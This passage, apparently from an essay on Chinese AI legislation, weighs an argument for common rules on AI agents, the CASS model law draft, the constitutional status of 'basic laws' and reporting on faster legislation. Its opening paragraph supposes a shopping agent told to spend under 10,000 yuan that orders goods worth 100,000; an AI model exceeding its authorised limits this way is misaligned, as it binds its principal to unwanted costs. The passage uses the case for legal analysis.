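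His argument fits a national law better than many others do. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to buy stock for under 10,000 yuan and it orders goods worth 100,000. The seller needs to know whose agent it was and whether the order binds the owner. The bank needs to know whether to release the payment. If the regulators of shopping platforms and banks answer these questions separately, the owner could be bound by a purchase that the bank refuses to pay for.

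But this is an argument for common rules on agents, which could go into a narrower statute or the Civil Code. Passing an existing draft quickly might not help either. The first CASS version's definition of AI covers agents, but the draft has no article on their identity or their authority to make purchases. Li's proposed title raises a smaller problem, because China's constitution reserves "basic laws" on civil, criminal and certain other matters for the annual session of the full National People's Congress. If Li meant the term in that sense, the law could take longer to pass than an ordinary statute, but he may only have meant a foundational law.

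Caixin used the same language as Li in November 2026, when its *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* reported that China would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation. Indefinite waiting now looks less likely, but either a short law like Zhang's or a detailed one like the CASS model law could fit that description. *中国人工智能立法：从防风险到求适配* (2026) assumes a law will be drafted and warns against building it around a long list of risks. It argues that this would treat AI as uniform, when systems differ in their abilities, stage of development and use. The hospital software and the shopping agent would need different safeguards even if one statute covered both.
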